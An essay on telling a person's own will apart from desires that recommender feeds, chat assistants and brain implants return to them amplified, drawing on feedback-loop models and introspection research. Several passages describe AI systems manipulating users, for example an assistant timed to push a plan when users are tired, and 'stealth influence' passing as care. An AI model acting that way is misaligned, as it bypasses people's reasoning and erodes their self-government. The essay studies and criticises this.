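# Telling a person's own will apart from a machine that returns their desires to them

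## The question, and what "own will" can mean

Recommender feeds, chat assistants and some brain implants work in a similar way. Each takes in signs of what a person wants, responds to them, and then takes in the person's reaction. A person and a machine in such a loop form a linked system. After many rounds, both have shaped what the person now wants, and it is hard to say whether someone who acts on such a desire is following their own will or a copy of it that the machine has returned to them. The problem is older than these machines. Philosophers study its general form under the headings of autonomy and authenticity, and economists argued in the 1950s and 1960s about whether wants that producers stir up deserve to be satisfied. Those economists did not have to consider systems that repeatedly adjust to one person, as feeds and assistants do.

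### The loop

A round has four steps. The person shows a want by saying it, typing it or lingering over a picture. The machine infers the want from that evidence. It then returns the want, perhaps as a ranked list of houses, a paragraph of advice or a pulse of current. The person acts on what came back, which gives the machine new data. The machine reflects a want if it returns it with the same content and strength the person gave it, and amplifies it if it returns it more strongly than the person expressed it, so that the want grows.

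*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models feedback loops in recommender systems. At each time step *t*, the system scores every item *i* for relevance to user *u*, shows the user the *k* highest-scoring items, and retrains on what the user chose. Users can also ignore the list and pick from items they already know about, following a separate score, R̂(*u*, *i*, *t*), which represents their intrinsic preference. The model can separate what a user wants from the system's estimate of it because the modeller defines both. Nobody has a record of R̂ for a real person, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from having to guess it from behaviour that the system's recommendations have already influenced.

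*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) objects that a number of earlier studies did not allow for recommended content changing the user's preferences over repeated rounds of recommendations. If preferences can change in this way, a prediction can come true because the user has drifted towards it, and not only because the system has got better at guessing.

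The recommender feed is the most familiar linked system. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical study of how feeds affect authenticity, describes how a feed is built in stages. The platform removes posts that break its rules, narrows what may be millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user, scores each by how engaging the user will probably find it, and reorders the list for variety. The scores rest mostly on past behaviour. The platform therefore records a want as a click, a share or a few seconds of attention, without the reason behind it, and uses that record to choose what to show next.

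A chat assistant with memory learns what people want from what they write to it. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) explains that a background process in ChatGPT goes through a user's past chats and keeps a running record of their projects, constraints and preferences, including ones the user never asked it to keep. In the company's example, a traveller with a few free days in Singapore gets an itinerary built around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning, because earlier chats had mentioned them. Users can read a summary of the record and correct it. Unlike a feed, the assistant can put a want back to the person in words, with arguments for it, months after they first expressed it. It can also take some of the action itself, by writing the plan or the letter.

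In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and an implanted stimulator sends current through them to treat Parkinson's disease, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and other conditions. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* distinguishes two designs. An open-loop device delivers a given level of stimulation until someone changes it based on how the patient reports feeling. A newer closed-loop device also records brain activity through its electrodes and uses it to adjust the current, so it can run the whole loop without the patient clicking or saying anything. It is still an awkward example of a machine that returns a person's desires, because it detects signs of a symptom rather than a desire. That difference is smaller when the symptom is a mood. One scientist quoted in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation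 Trials* imagined a patient who dismisses a tremor as a dysfunction but regards mood and energy as "much more your core sense of being".

### Ana, and three questions in one

Ana is an invented user. She has a job in the city and mildly likes the idea of quitting it and moving to the coast. When a house above a harbour appears in her feed, she stops scrolling for a few seconds, and soon the feed is full of coastal houses. She mentions the idea to her chat assistant, which brings it up again in later chats, praises it, and eventually drafts her resignation letter. A year later, she wants to move very much.

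The question "Is this her own will?" combines three questions, and people who disagree about a case like Ana's may be answering different ones. The causal question is how much of the desire's present strength comes from the feed and the assistant, and how much from Ana, her job and everything else that happened that year. Answering it requires a baseline, which states what she would have wanted under some alternative, such as a year with no feed or with a neutral one. The psychological question is whether Ana can recognise where the desire came from. The normative question is whether the desire has the authority that her own wants have, so that it gives her a reason to send the letter and her friends a reason to respect the decision.

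The answers can differ. Suppose the feed is the main cause of Ana's desire to go, and she knows it, but she visited the town in February, did the sums, and concluded that the feed had shown her something good. There is still a decent case that the desire is hers. Or suppose she would have wanted to go anyway, because she spent her childhood summers by the sea and dislikes her job, but she has read a lot about algorithms and is convinced that the feed put the idea in her head. She is then wrong about the source of a desire that hardly anyone would deny is her own. She could also correctly trace the craving to a year of scrolling and disown it, wishing it would go away, yet still be unable to sit in her office without thinking of the harbour.

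A real patient shows the same split. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes "Mr. B.", who had lived with OCD for 46 years when surgeons in Amsterdam implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within six months his score on the standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). About half a year after the operation he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else. Whenever the stimulators ran down, he went back to the Beatles, the Rolling Stones and the Dutch songs he had liked for decades.

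The causal question has an unusually good answer here, because Mr. B.'s preference disappears when the battery is flat, which provides a crude baseline. He is only one patient, though, and Mantione and colleagues allow that the current may have worked through his new self-confidence. Mr. B. also made the connection himself, remarking that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS". This evidence doesn't settle whether the taste is his. He approved of the change and called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version, but he was under stimulation when he approved. His device ran at fixed settings and took no readings from him, so the loop was incomplete. With a closed-loop device, the current would depend partly on him, and "the device did it" would be a less clear answer than it was for Mr. B.

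### Terms

A desire is wanting something. Together with a belief about how to get it, a desire moves a person to act, as Ana's desire to live by the sea moves her to look up rents. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Ana might prefer the coast to the city without feeling much desire for either. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want AI designers to attend to how preferences change over time. They sort preferences into layers of momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. Ana's pleasure in the next picture she scrolls to is a momentary want, while her idea of herself as someone who lives near water belongs to her identity. A year of scrolling could strengthen the pleasure alone or the self-image as well.

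A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt holds that such desires help determine which of a person's wants are their own. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but on reflection she does not endorse that want and would really like to paint.

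Autonomy is self-government, meaning control over which motives lead one to act. Someone who resolves every morning to stop drinking and is drunk by noon has lost that control, at least over drinking. Authenticity is being true to oneself, so that what one wants and does expresses who one is. The lawyer falls short of it, however competently she runs her life. People with brain implants explicitly worry about authenticity. *Using brain-computer interfaces*, a review, reports that researchers asked 15 people with open-loop stimulators about a closed-loop one. Some expected to express themselves better with it, and others feared a distorted sense of self. *Becoming more oneself*, a study of OCD patients after DBS, cautions that liking the change cannot be the only test, because coming closer to one's ideal self is different from becoming more oneself. The same caution applies to Mr. B.'s enthusiasm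 for Mr. B. II.

Persuasion changes what someone believes or wants by giving reasons, information or appeals. An assistant that changes Ana's mind by showing her the rents in a few harbour towns has persuaded her. Manipulation is influence that bypasses, exploits or disregards a person's reasoning, and accounts differ on which of these defines it. An assistant tuned to raise the subject on evenings when Ana is tired, because tired users agree more readily, would manipulate her.

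People can be manipulated without feeling pressured. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, uses the term "stealth influence" for pressure that passes as care or expertise, so that the user reaches a decision without noticing the pressure. On this view, consent proves little, because a user may be entirely satisfied after gradually handing over her judgement. The proposal looks at how the decision was made: whether the user had real alternatives, whether she could disagree, and whether her reasons were her own. Ana's chats might show signs of alternatives and room to disagree, but asking whether her reasons were her own just restates the original question.

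### Why outside influence cannot be the test

A test of whether Ana's desire is her own has to distinguish her part in it from the feed's. Requiring a desire to be free of all outside influence doesn't do this, though some writing on AI ethics comes close to that requirement. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes autonomy as a capacity to live and choose "without influence or manipulation", which treats influence and manipulation alike. Kant held a much stricter version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, he thought a free will operates independently of all "alien influences", including appetite and the pull of happiness. That standard may suit the moral law, which was Kant's concern, but it excludes Ana's own liking for the sea, an alien influence in his sense, along with the feed's part in her desire.

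A test that allowed no outside influence would also rule out the influence of parents, friends and books. Brown imagines a mother who asks her brash son, set on becoming an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. If he changes his mind, she is one cause of his new desire, but it would be strange to call the desire less his for that reason, and he may well know himself better. The lawyer, too, might have had no desire to paint until a colleague asked whether she always saw herself practising law. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that such influence is normal. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the odds are identical, so even the wording of a question affects what people want. Schools also try to shape children's values, and many people regard that as their job.

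The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) concedes that even people who govern themselves are subject to influences they did not authorise. A theory of autonomy has to explain what distinguishes the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine it, but they disagree about why.

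Economists argued over the same question. John Kenneth Galbraith held that production cannot be justified by satisfying wants that it creates. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes him as saying that if a person's wants are to be urgent, "they must be original with himself". In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man had no part in the demons' arrival, it would make sense to find him the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy the passion stirred them to greater effort, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Ana's feed is similar to this second case, with houses in place of shirts.

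Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that hardly any want is original in this way. He thought innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. His own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope came from a culture that had already produced their novels, and he argued that it would be absurd to call the taste unimportant for that reason. This is a good reply to Galbraith, but it shows only that a want can come from outside and still matter, not that every such want is a person's own. Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He denied that any producer could, because each is only one influence among many, including rival producers and the example of neighbours.

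Hayek had in mind producers who advertise to the general public. Ana's feed and assistant respond to her individually and adjust as she reacts, and together they may supply most of what she sees and hears about the coast. That does not prove that they determine what she wants, because she also has colleagues, friends who think the plan is mad, and other apps on her phone. But Hayek's reassurance rested on the factual claim that any one producer has little influence over what people want, and for a linked system that claim has to be checked case by case.

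## How a system reads a desire and returns it stronger

The influence of a feed or an assistant over what Ana wants depends on how it reads her desires and how strongly it returns them. Her behaviour is a weaker guide to her desires than it seems, and a slight exaggeration in what the system returns can add up over many rounds.

### Inferring a want from behaviour

Many recommender systems describe each user and each item by a list of numbers. For a house, one number might record how close it is to the sea and another how cheap it is, and Ana's two numbers would record how much she cares about each. The system multiplies each of Ana's numbers by the matching number for the house and adds the results. If a harbour house has 0.9 for the sea and 0.2 for cheapness, and Ana has 0.8 and 0.5, the house scores 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, which is a prediction that she will like it. When she clicks on the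 house or ignores it, the system adjusts her numbers. In practice the numbers rarely have such clear meanings, because the system uses whatever values best reproduce the reactions of many users.

The evidence behind the numbers is patchy. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, point out that people often buy a product and then give it one star, so even a purchase is an uncertain sign of liking. A missing click is even harder to interpret. Ana may have passed over a farmhouse because she dislikes farms, or because the feed never showed it to her. Because the feed mostly shows her things that already score well, the data it collects about her are biased towards its earlier predictions.

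Designers can reduce these problems with more and better data, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that no amount of observation removes. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. In their set-up, a person's policy is what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. Her planner turns the reward function into the policy, and contains all her rationality, habits and biases. An observer can see only the policy and has to infer the other two. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces the policy is compatible with what the observer sees.

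Suppose Ana's phone shows her a harbour house and a city flat, and she opens the harbour house. One pair of reward function and planner compatible with this choice gives the house a reward of 1 and the flat 0, with a rational planner that picks the highest reward. On this account, she opens the house because she wants it. Another pair gives the house −1 and the flat 0, with an anti-rational planner that picks the lowest reward. Now Ana wants to avoid the house but reliably acts against her own goal. A third pair gives both options 0, with a planner that outputs "open the house" whatever the rewards are. In this case, Ana has no goal and follows a fixed policy of opening harbour houses.

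Watching her for another year would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and all three pairs can reproduce it, so they also predict the same future taps. Their first theorem is more general, and shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy.

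Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. All three pairs score very well by this measure, because building any of them from the policy takes only a few extra instructions. Yet the pair with the rational planner looks odder over a lifetime than it did in a single choice, because it has to count every slip as something Ana wanted, including the wrong numbers she dialled. A believable account would separate her goals from her mistakes, and that takes a lot of information. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for things, and a full account of one person would have to give the size of that effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity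 cannot even rule out the opposite of a believable account, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable programming language, the odd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a believable account must be more complex, and they support this with examples like the chocolate and the wine.

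When Armstrong posted a plainer version on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that everyday cases rule out the odd pairs. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, and anyone can reject the idea that the reader wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that a case like this eliminates some reward functions, but replied that a great many remain, and that adding enough cases to single out the right one amounts to writing it by hand. The reader has a point, since nobody needs to take seriously the idea that Ana hates the sea. But her friends dismiss that idea because of assumptions about people in general, which they didn't get from her taps. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think humans must share many of them, or people would not agree so often about what someone else wants.

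Armstrong's post also gives a toy example close to Ana's situation. An agent keeps pressing one button. If an outsider presses button X, the agent switches to a second button, and if the outsider presses X again, it switches back. That is a complete description of the agent, and three accounts of its goals fit it. X may override what the agent really wants, as coercive brain surgery would. X may release the agent from something holding it back, such as tiresome social obligations. Or X may change which button the agent enjoys. If the feed is X, the city is the first button and the coast is the second, then the feed may have overridden Ana's will, freed it or given her a new taste, and her behaviour would be the same in each case.

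A feed's designers have to assume something about what viewing time means, and they usually assume that a longer look means a stronger want. The feed therefore treats ten seconds of tired staring at midnight like ten seconds of serious interest. The want it attributes to Ana comes partly from her and partly from its designers' decision about what counts as wanting.

### Wants that take shape when someone asks

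Even if Ana told her assistant what she wants, some guesswork would remain, because people's answers depend a good deal on how they are asked. Kanwal and Tran summarise research by Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, James Bettman and others, who found that people often put a preference together on the spot from the wording of the question, the alternatives on offer and other cues. In well-known experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher price on the second. If they had been consulting a stored ranking, they should have favoured the same bet both times.

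People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, and according to Kanwal and Tran this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Ana's early, mild liking for the coast may well grow in this way, but her hatred of a two-hour commute is firmer and probably wouldn't change.

Recommender systems can affect the preferences they predict. In randomised experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues review, researchers secretly raised or lowered predicted ratings for films, songs, television programmes or jokes, then showed people the altered predictions. An extra star in the prediction raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on a five-star scale. The effect appeared even when people had just watched the programme and so had little to be unsure about. In an experiment with songs, participants had to listen to a sample before naming the price they would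 pay, and each extra star still raised the price by almost 20%. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the prediction, and none removed the effect. Lists of recommended items without ratings had no discernible effect on people's judgements, so the displayed number seems to matter more than the recommendation.

Adomavicius and colleagues call this "preference pollution" because the system goes on to treat the inflated ratings as the user's true preferences, and so learns from reactions that its own predictions helped to produce. The term implies that the user had an unpolluted preference to begin with, which the experiments do not establish. Someone who has never thought about how many stars a joke deserves may have no rating in mind for the displayed prediction to distort.

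The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a similar objection to much of behavioural economics. When people choose inconsistently, economists often treat the inconsistency as error and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this preference purification. They argue that economists who do this assume there is a perfectly rational agent inside each person, cut off from the world by a faulty psychology, and that nothing in psychology shows that such an agent exists.

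Their objection leaves room for ordinary mistakes. If Ana falls for a house because she thinks it has three bedrooms, and it has one, correcting the mistake shows fairly clearly what she wanted. But if she prefers the coast after looking at harbours and the city after an evening with friends, someone looking for her "true" preference has to decide which experience distorted it, and there may be nothing about Ana that settles this. A baseline can still be useful. We can sensibly ask what Ana would have said and done after a year without the feed, even if the answer doesn't reflect a hidden ranking.

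### A small model of amplification

The next step is what happens to a want when the system returns it. An invented model with one equation is enough to show how amplification builds up. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

x(t+1) = x(t) + a(x0 − x(t)) + b(g − 1)x(t)

Here x(t) is the strength of Ana's want in round t, and x0 is its resting level, which it tends to return to when nothing stirs it up. In each round, she covers a fraction a of the distance back to rest. The system's exaggeration is g. At g = 1 the system returns the want unchanged, and at g = 1.2 it returns it 20% stronger. How far that difference moves her is b.

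Let x0 = 1, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, and suppose the want starts at its resting level, x0. An exact mirror (g = 1) makes the last term zero, so the want stays at 1. At g = 1.2, the first round adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.06. In the second round the want is 1.06, so the system adds 0.0636, while the pull back to rest takes away 0.006. The want keeps rising until the pull back equals the amount added, at x = a·x0 / (a − b(g − 1)) = 0.1 / (0.1 − 0.06) = 2.5. It gets halfway from 1 to 2.5 in about 17 rounds.

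| Exaggeration *g* | Level at which the want settles |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.43 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1.3 | 10 |
| 4/3 (about 1.33) or more | none: it grows without limit |

The want grows out of proportion to the exaggeration. Going from no exaggeration to 10% increases the want by less than half, but going from 20% to 30% quadruples it. When g is 4/3 or higher, the system adds at least as much as the pull to rest removes, whatever the size of the want, and no balance is possible. An outsider could therefore find two feeds almost equally exaggerated but their users very different. The table also shows that a system can weaken a want by playing it down.

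In this version, Ana's want returns to its old level if she leaves the system. Without the system, a want of 2.5 moves a tenth of the way back to its resting level each round, falling to about 1.5 after ten rounds. Mr. B.'s taste for Johnny Cash, which vanished whenever his stimulators ran down, looks like this kind of case.

The resting level may change, though. After months of thinking about the coast, Ana may have coastal friends and coastal habits, and a quiet day may no longer take her back to 1. Suppose the resting level moves 1% of the way towards the current want in each round. An exact mirror still leaves her at 1, but any g above 1 now makes the want grow without limit, because the resting level that used to hold it back rises with it. At g = 1.2, the want no longer stops at 2.5 and eventually grows by about 1% a round.

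Leaving also has a different result. After 50 rounds at g = 1.2, Ana's want is about 2.8 and its resting level is about 1.4. If she deletes the app then, the two drift together and meet at about 1.5, which is 50% above where she started. Someone who switched the feed off and measured its effect by how far her want fell would miss this lasting increase and mistake it for Ana's own want.

### Where the exaggeration comes from

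A system can exaggerate a want without misjudging it. A feed has to select what to show, and it usually selects the items with the highest scores. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard formula in which the chance of showing an item is proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score and β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. Suppose the system has two items to show Ana, a harbour house that scores 1 and a city flat that scores 0.5. At β = 1 it shows her the house 62% of the time, and at β = 10 more than 99% of the time. Its estimate of her preference is the same in both cases, but at the higher setting a moderate preference fills almost the whole feed.

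The system's record of a person can also drift from what she wants. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a 2020 simulation on existing data, found that a small initial bias grew as simulated users interacted with the recommendations, and that it shifted their profiles. The bias grew more for women, who were a minority in the data. This drift shows how a feed might return a want to Ana more strongly than she ever felt it. It doesn't show that anyone's wants had changed, because a profile is only the system's estimate.

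*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) comes close to measuring g. For each user, it compares how often items with a content warning, such as blood or gore, appear in the user's history and in 100 recommendations. On film data, a list of the most popular films amplified these items most. SVD, a personalised method, recommended them less often than they appeared in users' histories, which corresponds to a g below 1. On fan fiction data, random picks amplified them most and ALS, another personalised method, least. Neither a popularity list nor a random pick uses information about the individual. Someone who rarely watches gory films gets more gore from a popularity list because other people watch it, so it would be misleading to say that the system had returned her own desire more strongly. These comparisons use stored data and do not show how anyone would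 have reacted to the recommendations.

### The published models

Researchers have built several more serious models of the same loop. The models differ in what counts as a want and in whether the person or the system amplifies it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's interest in each item as a positive or negative number. They call the interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started. Their simplest case is the illustrative model in different notation: each round multiplies the interest by 1 + k and adds a constant, where k = b(g − 1) − a. The interest grows exponentially if k is greater than 0 and settles if k is between −2 and 0. They also consider interests that change partly by chance, when a system keeps showing the same item forever. If the interest always has some chance of rising when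 it is above a certain threshold, and of falling when it is below, they prove that under mild conditions it will almost certainly pass any limit.

In their simulation, a user saw five items at a time out of 100, for 5,000 rounds, and her interest in each item shifted a little depending on whether she clicked. One system, the "oracle", knew her interests perfectly and always showed the five strongest. It moved her interests away from their starting point faster than two learning algorithms that sometimes tried other items, and much faster than random choice. With every system except the random one, her strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Adding a little noise to the oracle's readings sped up the drift, because the oracle sometimes uncovered items that grew more quickly than her initial favourites. Adding more noise slowed it down. A feed that understood Ana perfectly could therefore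 still amplify her wants, if her interests grow with exposure as the simulation assumes.

Kalimeris and colleagues object that this model treats items as unrelated, so that a user's liking one harbour house gives no information about whether she will like the next. In their own model, a reaction to one item changes the scores of similar ones. They assume that she is a little more likely to enjoy an item than the system predicts if its score is positive, and a little less likely if its score is negative. The gap is largest for moderate scores and shrinks for items she already firmly likes or dislikes. Each time the system corrects its estimate, her reactions go slightly beyond the new one. They prove that, as long as the items are varied enough, the list of numbers that represents her preferences gets larger overall at every step. Her preferences stay the same only if she has none at all,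 and even the smallest preference grows. In simulations, the predicted chance that she would like an item moved towards either 0 or 1, which is what growth "without limit" means in practice.

In this model the exaggeration comes from the person's response, and the system only tries to keep up with her. In the illustrative equation it comes from the system. This difference matters a great deal in deciding whose want it is, but the want itself gives little evidence of it. The equation contains b and g only in the product b(g − 1), so a feed that exaggerates heavily to a stubborn user can produce exactly the same history as one that exaggerates mildly to an impressionable user. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about how people respond to different systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that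 designers should estimate such effects before they release a system.

Wants do not get stronger at all in the model of Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. They change direction. Both the user's preferences and each item are arrows of length 1, and the user likes an item if the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees. After each recommendation her arrow turns towards an item she likes or away from one she dislikes:

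new p = p + η(p·q)q, scaled back to length 1

Here p is her arrow, q is the item's, p·q measures how well they match, and η is the step size. If the item matches her exactly, the formula only lengthens her arrow and the scaling undoes that, so nothing changes, as with the exact mirror. Any other item she likes, shown repeatedly, pulls her arrow towards its own until the two all but coincide. Each round divides the tangent of the angle between them by 1 + η. If Ana starts 60 degrees away from a certain kind of harbour house and η is 0.1, the angle is about 34 degrees after ten rounds and less than 6 after thirty.

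In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender can get nearly perfect ratings by finding one item the user mildly likes and showing it forever, because she will come to love it. This is a problem for anyone who judges recommenders by their ratings. Showing her the closest available match also changes her preferences, since even a small mismatch eventually pulls them toward the item. Dean and Morgenstern's remedy is to choose at random among several items, with probabilities that make the pulls roughly cancel. This works only if the catalogue is varied enough and users become less easily moved over time. The system must also know the user's initial preferences. It can learn them only by showing her items and recording her reactions, and each item may change her preferences in the process.

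More recent work has changed what the models include, and Kanwal and Tran change the most. In their framework, the state of the world, the person's beliefs and her several layers of preference all change together from round to round, depending on what the AI does and how its designers have arranged the interaction. This separates changes in belief from changes in preference, which the older models do not distinguish. Ana may want the coast more because she has learned that rents there are lower than she thought, or because a year of pictures has made her like it more. The framework is general, but Kanwal and Tran do not say how any of these things change, so it does not predict when a want will grow.

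### What researchers have tested on people

The models of Jiang and colleagues and of Dean and Morgenstern are theoretical, tested at most on simulated users. Kalimeris and colleagues used real film and song ratings to set up some of their simulations, and they also ran an experiment on Facebook. They identified users for whom videos with borderline nudity made up more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, while a control group of the same size saw the usual recommendations. The treated group saw fewer and fewer of the videos relative to the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is some evidence that the users had been getting more of this material than they liked. The experiment didn't test whether the feed had strengthened their taste for it,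 because it measured what people saw and did after their exposure changed. If anything, the extra activity suggests that their desire for the videos hadn't grown to match the supply.

Evidence from ordinary use gives another reason for caution. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, by Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, tries to reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Automated programs that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. But studies of real users suggest that recommenders are not the main reason people watch extreme material, which they mostly reach by other routes, such as links from other websites. The paper explores the explanation that real users choose among recommendations according to their own preferences, and that extreme topics appeal strongly to only a few of them. A model that leaves out this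 choice will overstate what a feed does. The three older models also leave out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of recommendations that are too similar, which would weaken a want, such as Ana's for harbours, just when amplification was strongest.

The experiments with altered star ratings come closest to measuring part of the loop in people. An extra star on the display raised a person's own rating by 0.35 stars, which would make b about 0.35 in the illustrative equation, close to the invented value of 0.3. But the experiments measured the effect of one display on one rating of a song or a joke, and a wish to move house may be much harder to shift. Adomavicius and colleagues note that few researchers have checked whether the effect lasts a day, a week or a month. Without that evidence, nobody can give a value for a, the pull back to rest, or say whether the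 resting level moves. Both affect whether Ana's want would settle, keep growing or fade once she put the phone away.

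## What people can tell about the source of their own wants

Ana lived through the whole year, and she knows about thoughts and moods that never showed in her taps and pauses on the feed. If she could find the source of her desire for the coast by looking inward, nobody would need to infer it from her behaviour. Psychologists have tested this kind of self-knowledge for about fifty years. Their experiments give good reason to doubt what she would say about the causes of her desire, and some reason to doubt her memory of how it began. It is much harder to show that she is wrong about what she wants now.

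### Causes that people miss

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position might have played a part, virtually everyone denied it, usually "with a worried glance at the interviewer".

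People overlooked not only position, perhaps because it is such a silly reason, but also causes that they could easily remember. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things, such as a detergent. The pairs were meant to prompt particular answers, such as Tide, and they doubled the share of those answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even this was poor evidence of insight, because for some words many more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

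An older experiment suggests that people who correctly name the source of an idea can also be guessing. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they made a pendulum by tying a weight to a cord. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any role.

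People can even get cause and effect backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being cold and intolerant. Most of those who saw the cold version found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, and said these had made them like him less. The accent was the same in both films, so their dislike of him had made it irritating. Similarly, Ana may tell her friends that she wants to move because harbour towns are charming, when wanting to move is part of why she finds them so charming.

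Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the cause in their minds. People will be right when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible, and wrong otherwise. In one test, students read a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. A description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read the description thought it had increased it. Students whose copies left the description out predicted much the same effect as those readers reported.

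Under this theory, Ana may also blame the feed whether or not it had much effect, because most people have now heard that algorithms shape what they want, which makes the feed a plausible cause. Nisbett and Wilson also found this kind of error when they ran a power saw outside a room where students were watching a film. 55% of the students said that the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, but the ratings were no lower than anyone else's. So Ana's claim that the feed shaped what she wants needs checking as much as a denial would.

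There are good objections to generalizing from these experiments to all self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also allow that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right to say that something else mattered more. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what the experiment seemed to demand of them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) reconsiders the stockings experiment and argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper can know that she judged the last pair to be the best without knowing why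 being last helped it.

People also seem to do better at judging how much each feature of an option matters to them. In a 2025 study, Adam Morris and colleagues looked at choices between options with several attributes. They compared people's accounts of their choices with what the choices implied, and found the accounts fairly accurate. This is consistent with the stocking experiment. Ana may know that a sea view matters more to her than low rent, and her choices of houses may confirm this. She could still be unaware that the view came to matter so much because the feed showed her several hundred sea views.

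### Choices they never made

If people reconstruct their reasons, they might give equally good ones for a choice they did not make. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested this with a card trick. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained their choice. On three trials, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and the card the participant received showed the face they had turned down.

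Of 354 swaps, participants noticed only 46, or 13%, at once. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness." The figure rose to no more than 26% when every later sign of suspicion was counted, including faces that people picked out after learning about the trick. People did somewhat better when they could look at the photographs for as long as they liked, but no better when the two faces looked very different. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted a swap.

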